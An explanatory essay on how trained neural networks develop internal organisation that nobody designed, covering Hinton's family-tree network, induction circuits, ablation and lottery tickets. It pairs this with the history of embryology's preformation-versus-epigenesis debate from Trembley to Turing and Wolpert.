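# Inferring internal organisation in learned systems that was never explicitly designed

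## What does it mean for a trained network to have organisation nobody designed?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, not an engineer, sets these numbers, changing them in many small steps until the program does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. People who examine the trained program often find parts with distinct functions, although nobody designed them. One part may respond to a particular property of the input, while damage to another may spoil one ability and leave the rest nearly intact. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations, has to infer these parts because researchers can inspect the numbers but have no record of what they do.

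### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron, or unit, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve to give one output number, called its activation. Each weight is the strength of one connection. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of earlier ones. Activations change with the input, but the weights don't change once training is over.

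Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words produced by a program called a tokenizer. Nearly all of these models are transformers, an architecture that alternates blocks of neurons with attention heads. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one (researchers say that it "attends" to them), and copies information from them in those proportions. Every head and every block adds its output to a running total at each position, which later layers take as input.

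Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent calculates how the loss L would change if each weight w rose slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, Δw = −ε ∂L/∂w, where ε sets the step size. The optimiser is the exact rule for these steps. The weights start as random numbers, called the initial weights. A seed is a single number given to the random-number generator that determines the initial weights and other random choices, such as the order of the data. A researcher can reuse the seed to repeat a run exactly, or change it to vary only the random choices. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one point in training.

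### What designers specify

Designers choose a network's architecture (its components and how they connect), training objective, data, tokenizer and optimiser. Training produces the weights, and therefore the computation the network carries out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

Networks are often said to be grown, not built. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei credits Chris Olah, a fellow founder of the AI company Anthropic, with saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares the developer to someone raising a plant, who chooses the species, provides water, light and a trellis, and still cannot foresee the exact shape. The comparison is fair, though choosing the species and trellis already determines much about the plant. Saying that nobody designed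 a part of a network means that no one wrote that part down. It leaves open how much the designers' choices made the part likely, and whether the network organised itself in any stricter sense.

In perceptrons, the learning machines of the 1950s and 1960s, training determined less than it does in later networks, because engineers fixed by hand the detectors between input and output. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described an efficient way to compute the slopes used in gradient descent, working backwards from the output layer. This method could train hidden units, which sit between input and output and whose correct activity the task does not specify. The pressure to reduce the error determines what those units come to represent.

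### The family-tree network

The classic demonstration is Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). Hinton invented two families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. Their family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relationship words (father, aunt, nephew and so on) yield 104 facts about them. The network receives a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has-aunt", and should switch on the units for the right answers, here Margaret and Jennifer.

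The network has 24 input units for the people and 12 for the relationships. The people units feed one group of 6 hidden units, and the relationship units feed another 6. Both groups feed a middle layer of 12, which feeds a layer of 6, which feeds 24 output units, one per person. That makes 576 connections. Each person has their own input unit, so the input contains no information about who resembles whom. Colin's input is as different from his sister's as from an Italian grandfather's. Hinton chose this coding to remove clues that would have made the problem easy.

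Hinton started from random weights between −0.3 and 0.3 and trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes, after which it answered all 100 correctly. The weights from the 24 people to their 6 hidden units showed what those units encoded. Unit 1 mainly separated English from Italian. Unit 2 encoded generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate activation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. The data contained no labels for nationality, generation or branch. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so each English person and their Italian counterpart had nearly the same code. None of the six units encoded sex, which is surprising at first. Hinton's explanation is that each of the twelve relationship words already fixes the sex of the answer, and one hidden unit on the relationship side only predicted it.

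The remaining four facts served as a test. Hinton ran the experiment twice from different random weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. (Rumelhart and colleagues, in their better-known account, mention only the perfect score.) Eight answers make a very small test, but the questions were hard. In training, the person in each question had never appeared with the correct answer and had often appeared with other people, so a method that merely matched inputs to outputs would have favoured a wrong answer. In every test case the network also slightly activated the right person's counterpart in the other family, which is what a shared code for the two trees should produce.

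The evidence for the roles themselves is weaker. Hinton inferred them from a picture of the weights, and named a role for only three of the six units. A label that fits a unit's weights well doesn't show that the network's answers depend on that unit. Showing that would require disabling the unit and seeing which answers fail.

### Three separate questions

Describing a network's organisation means saying what its parts are, how they are grouped and connected, and what each contributes to what the network does. A designer can specify some of these and leave the rest to training. In the family-tree network, Hinton chose the units and wired them into separate groups for people and relationships, so training determined only what each unit contributed.

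Training determines more of the organisation in a language model. Designers decide that there will be attention heads, but not which heads will work together. The design doesn't fully determine what the parts are either, since a single neuron often responds to several things that look unrelated to a human reader, as Barez and colleagues describe. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents in one neuron or in a direction across many, and which no designer specified.

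Occasionally all three questions can be answered completely. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to detect whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical about its middle. In each hidden unit, the weights from mirrored positions came out equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancel to zero, both hidden units stay off and the output unit stays on. The weights on each side of the middle are in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives every possible half-row a different sum, so only its mirror image can cancel it. Any other row turns on one of the hidden units, which turns off the output unit. Nobody designed this solution, but it can be checked with pencil and paper, which is not possible for large networks.

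### The induction circuit and ablation

The best-studied undesigned part of a language model is the induction circuit. A circuit is a set of components whose interaction carries out one identifiable computation, and this one completes repeated patterns. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", where the circuit makes "sat" more likely as the next token. Treating each word as one token, it works in two steps:

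1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position information about the token just before it. The position of the first "sat" now carries the information "preceded by *cat*".
2. A head in a later layer, operating at the second "cat", attends to positions that carry "preceded by *cat*". That leads it to "sat", and it raises the probability of that token.

When token A is followed by B and A later appears again, the circuit predicts B, whatever A and B are. It therefore works on repeated random strings of tokens that no training text contained, where a memorised table of common word pairs would fail. Olsson and colleagues use such strings to identify the heads involved.

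Induction heads are ordinary attention heads that learn their mechanism in standard training, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) stress in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They also studied a simplified two-layer transformer, trained on item–label pairs under idealised conditions, and proved that training can move its weights in only 19 independent directions. Just three of these mattered in their experiments. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final query attend to the label whose item matches, and one sends that label to the output.

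Ablation tests whether a network depends on such a part. The researcher removes the part's output, or replaces it with something uninformative, and measures what changes. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports setting the output of all induction heads to zero in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that were predicting artificial token sequences. The two smaller models' performance fell to chance. The largest model got much worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it could do part of the task. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect. This control matters because almost any damage might reduce performance a little.

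Ablation results also depend on what the experimenter measures. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as a text goes on, by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all of it, while removing most other heads seemed to increase it. Olsson and colleagues suggest that removing those other heads made ordinary prediction worse, which left more tokens that repetition in the text could help predict.

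### Four candidate sources

Four things could account for a part like this: the architecture, the data, the initial weights and the training process. (The tokenizer counts with the data here, and the objective and the optimiser with the training process.)

Architecture affects whether the induction circuit forms. A single head computes its attention from two tokens and has no access to the tokens before them, so the circuit needs two layers and does not develop in one-layer transformers. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each head could also draw directly on the preceding token, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning they had lacked. But an architecture that permits the circuit does not guarantee it. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) kept the architecture of a 3-million-parameter language model fixed and changed how heavily certain tokens counted in training.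 The circuit formed sooner when tokens closely tied to it had more weight, and later or not at all when they had less. Similarly, Hinton's network had no unit for sex, but he expected more pressure to encode the first person's sex if the list of relationships had included "spouse".

The initial weights can matter because two units in a layer with the same connections and the same starting weights get identical changes from gradient descent, so they never come to do different jobs. Random starting values prevent this, and presumably determined which unit came to represent nationality. Yet Muşat and colleagues did their mathematics for weights that all start at zero, and the circuit still forms. Their model has only one head per layer, so it has no identical heads to separate.

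The training process also affects how a network is organised. Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, a common technique called weight decay, to make the result easier to interpret. This penalises the sum of the squared weights, and since (½w)² + (½w)² is less than w², two units sharing a job at half strength incur a smaller penalty than one unit doing it alone. Hinton noted that pairs of near-duplicate units sometimes developed as a result. Neither the families nor the wiring would explain why such a network has two units where one would do.

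### Why the source matters

Test scores are not enough to predict what a network will do on new inputs. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Wang and Murfet studied a clean case by training small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets are balanced, using data that two algorithms fit perfectly. One algorithm checks the nesting, and the other checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The two give different answers for ")(", but the training data contained no strings on which they disagreed. By altering the data, Wang and Murfet shifted the share of networks that learned each algorithm.

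Looking inside a single finished network can mislead too. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher interviewed in 2025 for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, points to image classifiers in which some neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers stopped such neurons from developing during training, although someone who saw only the finished network would naturally conclude that it needed them.

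Knowing where a fault came from helps a developer decide how to correct it. Different data may correct a fault that comes from the data, while one that comes from an unlucky random seed may disappear on retraining, or appear in the next model for no visible reason. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues observe that most current methods for making models behave as intended work by shaping the training data, and so affect internal organisation only indirectly. They seriously consider, but reject, the objection that a structural understanding may be unnecessary for this purpose or unattainable. Barez and colleagues caution that even correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. In the linear approximation that Wang and Murfet use, re-weighting the available data cannot produce some internal changes, so a developer who wanted one of those would have to change something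 else about the training run.

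## What did experiments on regeneration and embryos show about where form comes from?

A freshly laid hen's egg contains nothing that looks like a chick, yet three weeks later a chick hatches from it. Biologists were arguing about where that form comes from long before anyone trained a neural network. Some believed in preformation, the view that the chick's form, or whatever determines it part by part, is there from the start, while others believed in epigenesis, the view that form arises step by step from material that did not have it. Researchers who study networks now borrow both terms, but whether the analogy fits depends on what the biologists found, and their evidence was often less decisive than either side believed.

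### Preformation as the mechanists' answer

Epigenesis, the older idea, holds that an animal acquires its heart and other organs gradually. Aristotle, who studied chick embryos, thought a soul guided this process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Biological Development* (2022) explains that this view became harder to defend once many natural philosophers held that nature contains only matter in motion. They could explain how a small animal grows into a large one, but not how moving particles could assemble an animal. A guiding force would have solved the problem, but it looked too much like the soul they had given up.

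Nicolas Malebranche, a French philosopher and priest, held that God made all the plants and animals of future centuries at the Creation, and that they have only grown since, through the ordinary laws of motion. In the usual version, each organism was encased in its parent's reproductive organs, the parent in its own parent's, and so on back to the first member of the species. Detlefsen, in *Explanation and Demonstration in the Haller-Wolff Debate*, calls this theory preexistence, to separate it from the weaker claim that an organism has its form before conception but got it from some natural cause. Ovists placed the miniature organism in the egg, and spermists in the sperm. Nicolaas Hartsoeker, who drew a tiny man inside a sperm in 1694, estimated that if wheat had been encased this way for six thousand years, the first grain and the latest would differ in size by a factor of 1 followed by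 thirty thousand zeros (Meyer, 1932, *Essays on the History of Embryology*).

Regeneration posed a different problem for preformation. If the egg contains one miniature crayfish with two claws, a crayfish that has lost a claw should have no way to grow a third. In 1712 the French naturalist René-Antoine Ferchault de Réaumur reported to the Paris Academy of Sciences that severed claws do regrow. Linda Hall Library's *René Antoine Ferchault de Réaumur* describes the discovery as sensational because it conflicted with preformation. According to *Urodele limb and tail regeneration in early biological thought* (Dinsmore, 1996), such cases aroused little lasting curiosity because they came with an explanation. Réaumur concluded that the new claw, too, had existed beforehand in miniature. Claude Perrault had already said in 1688 that lizards' tails regrow from preformed germs, which lie in the body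 and unfold when needed, though nobody had observed these germs.

### Hydra and worms cut into pieces

In June 1740 Abraham Trembley, a Genevan tutor working in Holland, found a small green organism in ditch water. It looked like a plant, but it moved its tentacles and could change its position, so he could not tell whether it was a plant or an animal. Pieces of a plant were known to grow into new plants, while animals were thought to die when cut up. Trembley therefore cut one of the organisms in two, leaving all the tentacles on one piece, and reasoned that if both pieces survived it must be a plant. Baker reports in *Trembley, Abraham* that both pieces grew into complete organisms that Trembley could not tell apart. By his own rule the organism was a plant, but it moved about like an animal. In *Abraham Trembley (1710-1784)*, Sunderland compares its gait to an inchworm's. Réaumur judged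 it an animal in March 1741, and zoologists now call it a hydra. The experiment had refuted the assumption that animals die when cut up.

Other people could easily check the result because Trembley sent them live hydras by post. The first fifty reached Réaumur dead because the wax seal on the bottle had kept out the air. Before trying again, Trembley carried three hydras in a bottle on a ride of about twenty-five miles to see whether they would survive. The next batch arrived alive, and Réaumur repeated the cutting the same evening. Fellows of the Royal Society saw the demonstration in London in March 1743, after which the sceptical jokes stopped. Ratcliff (2004), in *Abraham Trembley's Strategy of Generosity and the Scope of Celebrity*, argues that this generosity with specimens contributed more to Trembley's success than his experimental method.

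The American embryologist Thomas Hunt Morgan later described the experiments of this period in *Regeneration* (1901). A hydra cut into three or four pieces produces as many animals. Splitting its head lengthwise gives two heads, and splitting the new heads gives four and then eight, each behaving as a separate individual on a shared stalk. Trembley could also turn two animals into one by pushing a hydra tail first through the mouth of another until they fused. When he turned hydras inside out, they survived, and he concluded that the outer layer and the lining had each changed into the other. Biologists now know that cells of the original outer layer can migrate back to the outside, which Trembley could not tell from the animals' recovery alone.

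These results were much harder to reconcile with preformation than the regrowth of a crayfish's claw, since half of an adult had become a whole one. Albrecht von Haller, a leading Swiss physiologist, switched to epigenesis after learning of them. Trembley avoided theory. His cousin Charles Bonnet, a committed preformationist, began cutting up freshwater worms in 1741. As many as fourteen pieces of one animal grew into complete worms, each with a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. When he cut off a new head, another grew. One worm regrew its head eight times, and none did so more than twelve times. A few pieces grew two heads. In another species, the rear piece grew a second tail where its head should have been.

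Bonnet still used germs to explain regeneration. In 1764 he wrote that large animals have ovaries in one region of the body, but that the body of a worm or a hydra is "a kind of universal ovary", with germs all through it, so any piece would contain some. This could also explain why a worm regrows only a limited number of heads, since its stock of germs could run out, although the worm might instead stop because repeated amputation had weakened it. The idea can explain why a tail sometimes grows in place of a head only by assuming that the wrong germ unfolded.

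### Spallanzani's salamanders

Bonnet could treat worms and hydras as special cases, low in the scale of animals, but a salamander has four legs with bones, muscles and toes. In November 1765 Lazzaro Spallanzani, a professor at Modena, wrote to tell Bonnet that salamanders regrow their tails. Bonnet replied that the aim should be to find out whether the new part exists in miniature within a germ or comes from the lengthening of old fibres. By the following April Spallanzani had operated on more than two hundred animals, and in June 1767 he reported that legs grow back as well. Morgan describes one experiment in which Spallanzani cut off all four legs and the tail six times in three summer months. They regrew each time, and he calculated that the new parts must have contained 647 bones.

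A salamander that has lost a foot regrows a foot, and one cut through the upper leg regrows the rest of the leg and the foot. If these parts grew from preformed germs, the animal would need either a separate germ for every level at which it might be injured, or germs of whole limbs that unfold only in part. After repeating the experiments himself, Bonnet announced in 1777 that the bud on the stump was the limb itself, "highly concentrated and greatly reduced in size". He added that a salamander probably contains many germs of different orders, depending on what may need replacing. Some regrown feet had too few or too many toes, and Dinsmore thinks such cases moved Bonnet away from nested generations towards a store of separate repair germs.

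Bonnet made each revision to his theory after seeing the result it was meant to explain. He could suppose an invisible germ of any kind, in any place, so the theory was compatible with a whole leg, half a leg, a leg with extra toes or no leg at all. Because none of these outcomes could count against the theory, none was much evidence for it. Spallanzani looked for direct evidence, but his search was also unreliable because he knew what he hoped to find. In the same letter that reported the legs, he claimed to have found tadpoles already present in unfertilised frogs' eggs.

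Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon, the best-known epigenesist of the time, explained development by "organic molecules" and an "internal mould", which were as invisible as the preformationists' germs. The dispute was also religious, because epigenesis seemed to give matter the power to form itself without God. Bonnet privately accused Buffon of secretly trying to weaken one of the best proofs of God's existence.

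### Haller and Wolff on the chick embryo

By 1758 Haller had returned to preformation, partly because of what he saw in incubated eggs. In 1759 Caspar Friedrich Wolff, a young German physician, defended epigenesis in his dissertation and sent Haller a copy. They argued until Haller died in 1777. Both had watched the chick's organs become visible one after another, with the heart later than some others. Haller held that the organs had been there all along, too small and transparent to see, while Wolff held that they had not existed before they appeared.

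Haller's most admired argument came from anatomy. The covering of the yolk is continuous with the chick's intestine, and the yolk gets its arteries from the chick. Hens have yolks in their ovaries before they mate, so Haller reasoned that if the yolk is part of the chick, the chick must be in the hen too. Meyer reports that even Spallanzani hailed this as a crucial fact. But Haller assumed that two parts joined in the embryo were always joined. Wolff's *De formatione intestinorum praecipue* (1768) undermined that assumption by describing how a flat, leaf-like layer rolls inwards to form the intestine. An intestine made this way can be continuous with its surroundings without having existed earlier as an intestine. Wolff thought this left "almost no doubt" about epigenesis, as quoted in *The Making of a Body and a Field* (Oxford University Press).

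Wolff also had to answer the objection that organs might be present in the embryo before anyone can see them. *History of embryology in Russia* (Blyakher, 1955) reports that after 28 hours of incubation Wolff found loosely connected globules, with no heart, vessels or red blood. After 36 hours there was a heart, a curved tube that did not yet beat and was not attached to any vessel. Wolff accepted that things may exist unseen, but argued that these organs could not, because they are made of globules that a moderately powerful microscope can show. A transparent part, he argued, becomes visible once the observer separates it from its surroundings. He wrote that he could prove there was no gold coin in his bag, because he would see or feel one. Failing to find something is evidence of its absence only if the search would have revealed it, and Wolff gave reasons for thinking that his would.

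Haller also experimented, as Detlefsen recounts. He pushed with a scalpel at the yellow lines around the embryo that later fill with red blood. The colour did not spill and the lines sprang back into place, so he concluded that they were already closed vessels. This is good evidence that the vessels form before the blood turns red, but it cannot show that they existed before fertilisation, let alone since the Creation. Wolff believed that an "essential force" drives nutritious fluids through a growing organism, and he imitated it by moving the juices of plants with a needle until new channels formed. This showed that such a force could form channels, but not that it existed.

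Historians disagree about why Haller and Wolff could not settle their debate. Shirley Roe, who wrote the standard study of it, thinks they interpreted shared observations through different convictions about God, mechanism and scientific explanation. Detlefsen replies that they were not quite seeing the same thing. Haller came to embryos after years of work on complete animals, in which the heart and vessels are useless without each other, so he expected to find the essential structure all at once. Wolff tried to reproduce a process and was content to show how it went.

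Each position also had a weakness that more dissection would not fix. Haller asked why an essential force should produce a chicken from a hen and a peacock from a peahen. Wolff eventually answered that every species has its own kind of "qualified" living matter, which God created and parents pass on. He still denied that this matter contained any of the parent's structure, but he held that it determined the offspring's structure. His view was therefore closer to his opponents' than the names of the two positions suggest.

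### Weismann's determinants and Hertwig's objection

In the nineteenth century biologists stopped looking for miniature animals and asked whether something in the egg fixes each part in advance. In *The Cell in Development and Inheritance* (1900), Edmund B. Wilson described one such theory as an "after-image" of preformation because it held that the egg contains particular regions or substances destined to form organs, though not the organs themselves.

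August Weismann gave the most detailed account in 1892, after trying for years to work out an epigenetic theory and concluding that epigenesis was impossible. He proposed that the chromosomes in the nucleus of the fertilised egg consist of units called determinants, each corresponding to some character of the body. In his theory, successive cell divisions share out the determinants unequally until each cell has only those it needs to become its own type. What a cell becomes therefore depends on forces inside it, not on its neighbours, and the embryo is a mosaic in which each piece would develop the same way wherever it lay.

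Oscar Hertwig replied in 1894 that explaining a muscle cell by the muscle determinants it received "merely transfers to an invisible region the solution of a problem". The explanation restates the fact to be explained, in a place that no one could inspect. Hertwig compared it to eighteenth-century preformation. He thought that cells become different because of their relations to one another and to the whole.

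The objection is a fair criticism of determinants as an explanation, but an experimenter could test the idea of determinants without seeing one, which was not true of Bonnet's germs. If the first division gives the two cells different determinants, either cell on its own should be able to make only its own part of the body.

### Half an embryo or a whole one

Wilhelm Roux noticed that injuries to a frog's egg correspond to defects in the embryo, and that the first division often coincides with the line between the animal's future left and right sides. *Experimental Embryology* (1909) reports that the two coincided in 80 per cent of a small number of eggs. In an experiment published in 1888, Roux pierced one of the first two cells with a hot needle and left it attached to the other. Morgan described the procedure and what followed in *Development of the Frog's Egg* (1897). In about a fifth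 of the eggs, the uninjured cell survived and kept dividing, and most of these eggs became half-embryos. They had half of the plate that forms the brain and spinal cord, ending at the boundary with the injured cell. The notochord, a supporting rod along the midline, was complete but smaller than usual. Roux concluded that the parts of an early embryo develop independently, like the pieces of a mosaic.

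In 1891 Hans Driesch tried the same thing with sea urchins, whose first two cells separate completely when shaken. He expected to confirm Roux's result, and for some hours he seemed to, since each separated cell divided as though its partner were still there and produced an open half-sphere. By the next morning the half-spheres had closed into complete, swimming embryos of half the normal size, which later became apparently normal larvae. Single cells from the four-cell stage could do the same. Driesch concluded that the early cells are all equivalent and that a cell's position in the whole decides what it becomes, so if the cells could be exchanged, each would develop according to its new position.

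Roux kept the mosaic theory but proposed that each cell also receives a complete "reserve idioplasm" (idioplasm was the name for the hereditary substance that directs development). This reserve divides equally, does nothing in normal development, and becomes active after an injury. On this account, regeneration had begun so quickly in Driesch's larvae that no one noticed the half-embryo stage. Roux had some evidence for this, since the separated cells did start out as halves, and his own half-embryos often grew their missing sides later, sometimes overnight. But the addition let him count half-embryos as support for the mosaic theory without counting whole ones as evidence against it.

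Morgan argued similarly about eggs squeezed between glass plates. Compression changes the order and direction of the divisions, so nuclei end up in different regions from usual, yet the embryos are normal. If the nuclei had divided unequally, the animal should have been scrambled. Roux suggested that pressure had changed the order in which the nuclei shared out their contents, which Morgan dismissed as a way of saving the theory. Morgan also argued that nothing visible in dividing nuclei supported unequal division, and that the elaborate machinery of cell division seemed made to split the material exactly. In the preface to *Regeneration*, he drew the general rule from such cases that the chief value of a hypothesis is that one can verify it.

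The frog results still needed explaining, because Roux's half-embryos were real. The biologists Endres and Walter obtained them too. Hertwig had repeated the experiment and reported whole embryos, but Morgan suspected that in many of Hertwig's eggs the injured cell had survived and contributed to the embryo, since Hertwig did not report watching each egg divide. Oskar Schultze then found that an uninjured egg could produce two embryos. He held eggs upside down from the two-cell stage, and many developed into joined twins.

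A frog's egg has a dark upper half and a pale lower half full of heavy yolk, and its contents tend to flow when it is inverted. In 1894 Morgan killed one cell in each egg with a hot needle, discarded every egg in which the injured cell went on dividing, and then left some eggs upright and inverted others. Every surviving cell that he observed in an upright egg gave a half-embryo. Most of those in inverted eggs gave a whole embryo of half size. One inverted egg gave a half-embryo even though its contents had clearly moved, so movement alone did not fully explain the result. Morgan thought the result might depend on the kind of movement or on how far the living cell stayed connected to the injured one.

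In 1910, Jesse Francis McClendon became the first to separate a frog embryo's first two cells. He removed one, and the other formed a whole embryo. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia lists McClendon's work alongside Driesch's as a challenge to Roux, who continued to believe in predetermined development.

Roux had therefore discovered what the surviving cell does while its dead neighbour is still attached and its own contents stay in place, but he took this for the limit of what it could do. The same damage to the same cell led to different results depending on whether the experimenter left the dead cell alone, turned the egg over or removed the dead cell. Researchers could find out what the surviving cell was capable of only by comparing these procedures.

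Driesch's result also did not hold for every animal. When Driesch, Morgan and others separated the first two cells of comb jellies, which are transparent sea animals with eight rows of swimming paddles, each cell produced a larva with four rows. These larvae were not exact halves, because a normal larva has four pouches around its stomach and a half-larva usually had two and a smaller third. Experimenters also cut pieces from comb-jelly eggs before they divided, and in most cases the part that kept the whole nucleus still produced a defective larva. The defect came from losing cytoplasm, the material outside the nucleus, whereas Weismann had placed the determinants inside the nucleus.

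Morgan saw that the evidence raised problems for both theories. The claim that the nucleus divides unequally was false or at least unsupported. But if the early cells were strictly equivalent, he could not imagine how their interaction would ever make them different.

### Accounts of form without a miniature plan

In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold showed that a small region of an embryo can change what the tissue around it becomes. Mangold took a piece from the dorsal lip of a newt embryo, the edge of the opening through which cells move inside to form the inner layers. She grafted it into an embryo of another newt species, next to tissue that had not yet specialised. The host developed a second body joined to its own. Host cells formed part of this second body, so the graft had not produced it alone. Spemann called the dorsal lip the "organizer".

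The transplant is strong evidence that the host tissue was not a mosaic of cells with fixed fates, since such cells could not have joined a second body. It does not show that the graft contained a plan of a newt, because the host cells had to be able to respond and may have supplied most of the specific detail themselves. Many embryologists supposed that the organizer gives off a chemical whose concentration falls with distance, but for decades they had no detailed account of how this worked.

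The mathematician Alan Turing addressed Morgan's problem directly in 1952, with a model in which a uniform tissue becomes patterned. Two chemicals, X and Y, react with each other and diffuse through the tissue. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, slightly adapted, their concentrations change according to

∂X/∂t = f(X, Y) + Dₓ∇²X

∂Y/∂t = g(X, Y) + Dᵧ∇²Y

The functions f and g describe the reactions. The terms with ∇² describe diffusion, which moves each chemical from higher to lower concentration at a speed set by Dₓ or Dᵧ. The activator X promotes its own production and that of Y, while the inhibitor Y suppresses X.

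Diffusion normally evens things out, so it is surprising that it can produce a pattern. Suppose that the tissue starts uniform and in balance. Near that balance, let a be the rate at which extra activator increases its own production, and d the rate at which extra inhibitor decays. Two conditions then matter:

- Without diffusion, a small disturbance must die away, which requires a < d.
- With diffusion, some disturbance that varies from place to place must grow, which requires aDᵧ > dDₓ.

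Together, these conditions imply that the inhibitor must diffuse faster than the activator (Dᵧ > Dₓ). They are necessary but not sufficient. A spot with slightly more activator makes still more of it, and also makes inhibitor. The inhibitor spreads quickly, so its concentration is too low to stop growth at the spot but high enough nearby to prevent another spot. This produces peaks whose spacing depends on the reaction and diffusion rates. Chance decides where the first peaks form, and no part of the system contains a representation of the whole pattern.

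Equivalent cells can therefore become different through interaction, provided they are not perfectly identical, and random fluctuations ensure they never are. This does not show that embryos work this way. Turing called his model "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification". The biologist Conrad Waddington objected at the time that a perfectly uniform starting point is unrealistic, because an egg already has some internal differences. Biologists have since used versions of the model to reproduce fish markings, the spacing of hair follicles and many other patterns, but a model that produces the right pattern may still have the wrong mechanism.

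Lewis Wolpert's theory of positional information (1969) uses such differences. Each cell specialises according to a value set by its position, typically the local concentration of a chemical that diffuses from a source. Wolpert illustrated this with a row of cells that forms a French flag. In 1970, Francis Crick proposed a simple way to supply the values. A cell at one end keeps the chemical at a fixed concentration C₀, and a cell at the other end destroys it. Once the concentration at each point stops changing, it falls in a straight line along the row, C = C₀(1 − x/L), where x is the distance from the source and L is the length of the row. If cells turn blue above two-thirds of C₀, red below one-third and white in between, the row forms three equal bands.

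The formula depends only on the ratio x/L. A row half as long, with a source at one end and a sink at the other, therefore makes a complete flag half the size. This kind of result had surprised Driesch, but here it requires neither a reserve plan nor a force that aims at wholeness.

But the gradient alone does not determine the flag pattern. The same slope would give different bands if the cells responded at different concentrations, so the theory also has to explain where the cells' rules for responding come from. In the early 1970s Wolpert came to attribute these rules to a program in the genes, from which one could in principle compute the adult. Some philosophers of biology have called that a return to preformation.

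In 1988 Wolfgang Driever and Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard found a gradient of this sort in fruit flies. The concentration of a protein called bicoid along the embryo controls the formation of the head and thorax, and changing the number of copies of the bicoid gene in the mother changes where those parts develop. The mother thus provides a difference between the egg's two ends, rather than a miniature fly, and the embryo's own genes respond to that difference.

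## How much of a network's organisation is present before training?

The dispute over preformation has a counterpart in the study of neural networks. A network starts with an architecture and a set of random initial weights. Someone who thinks that its later organisation is "already there" could mean three different things:

- The structure is there at the start, and training only uncovers it.
- The start biases which structure forms, but training still has to form it.
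- The start only makes learning possible, and other things determine what forms.

*What is there in the neural network before learning happens ?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, borrows Leibniz's comparison of the mind to veined marble. Any block of marble contains every statue that would fit inside it, but only in the sense that a sculptor could remove the rest. Veins make some statues easier to carve than others. The essay also summarises the lottery ticket hypothesis as "training is more like excavation than creation", but the experiments behind that hypothesis support a weaker claim.

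### Lottery tickets

Engineers can often prune a trained network, which means deleting most of its weights, with little loss of accuracy. But if they train such a sparse network from scratch, it usually learns slowly and ends up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found an exception by the following procedure:

1. Give a network random initial weights, and save a copy of them.
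2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights that are now closest to zero. The record of which weights survive is the mask.
4. Reset each surviving weight to its own initial value.
5. Retrain the survivors alone, and compare them with a control that has the same mask but new random values.

Frankle and Carbin usually repeated steps 2 to 4, deleting a fifth of the remaining weights each time. Seven rounds leave about 21% of the weights, since 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21.

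Frankle and Carbin tried this on a network of 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights, the reset network reached its lowest loss on held-out data 38% sooner than the full network. It reached that point 2.51 times faster than the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its initial weights were a lucky random draw.

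The ticket and the control have the same connections, so the initial values must explain the difference. This is good evidence that the initial values affect how well a sparse network learns, but not that the solution was present before training. The winning weights moved further during training than the other weights did, whereas weights that started out nearly trained would be expected to move less. Frankle and Carbin measured speed and accuracy, not what any part of the network does, so the result provides little evidence about whether a particular circuit was more likely to form. The "excavation" reading also depends on the assumption that ordinary training works by finding a well-initialised subnetwork and training it, which Frankle and Carbin conjectured but did not test.

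The initial values also matter less when many weights remain. Other researchers had reported that pruned networks train well from new random values. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this for VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, as long as they deleted no more than 80% of the weights. The original values gave a clear advantage only when they deleted more.

### Resetting larger networks

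In deeper networks the procedure worked only if training took smaller steps, or began with small steps and gradually increased them. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, 2019) tested four image classifiers with standard settings and found no winning ticket at the start of training in any of them. For ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the full network was about 76.1% accurate. The weights that survived pruning reached 73.7% when retrained from their original values and 73.4% when retrained from new random values. A randomly chosen set of weights reached 73.1%.

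The pruned network matched the full network's accuracy when the researchers reset its remaining weights to their values from shortly after training began. The necessary delay ranged from about 0.8% of training for a small classifier to 5.5% for ResNet-50.

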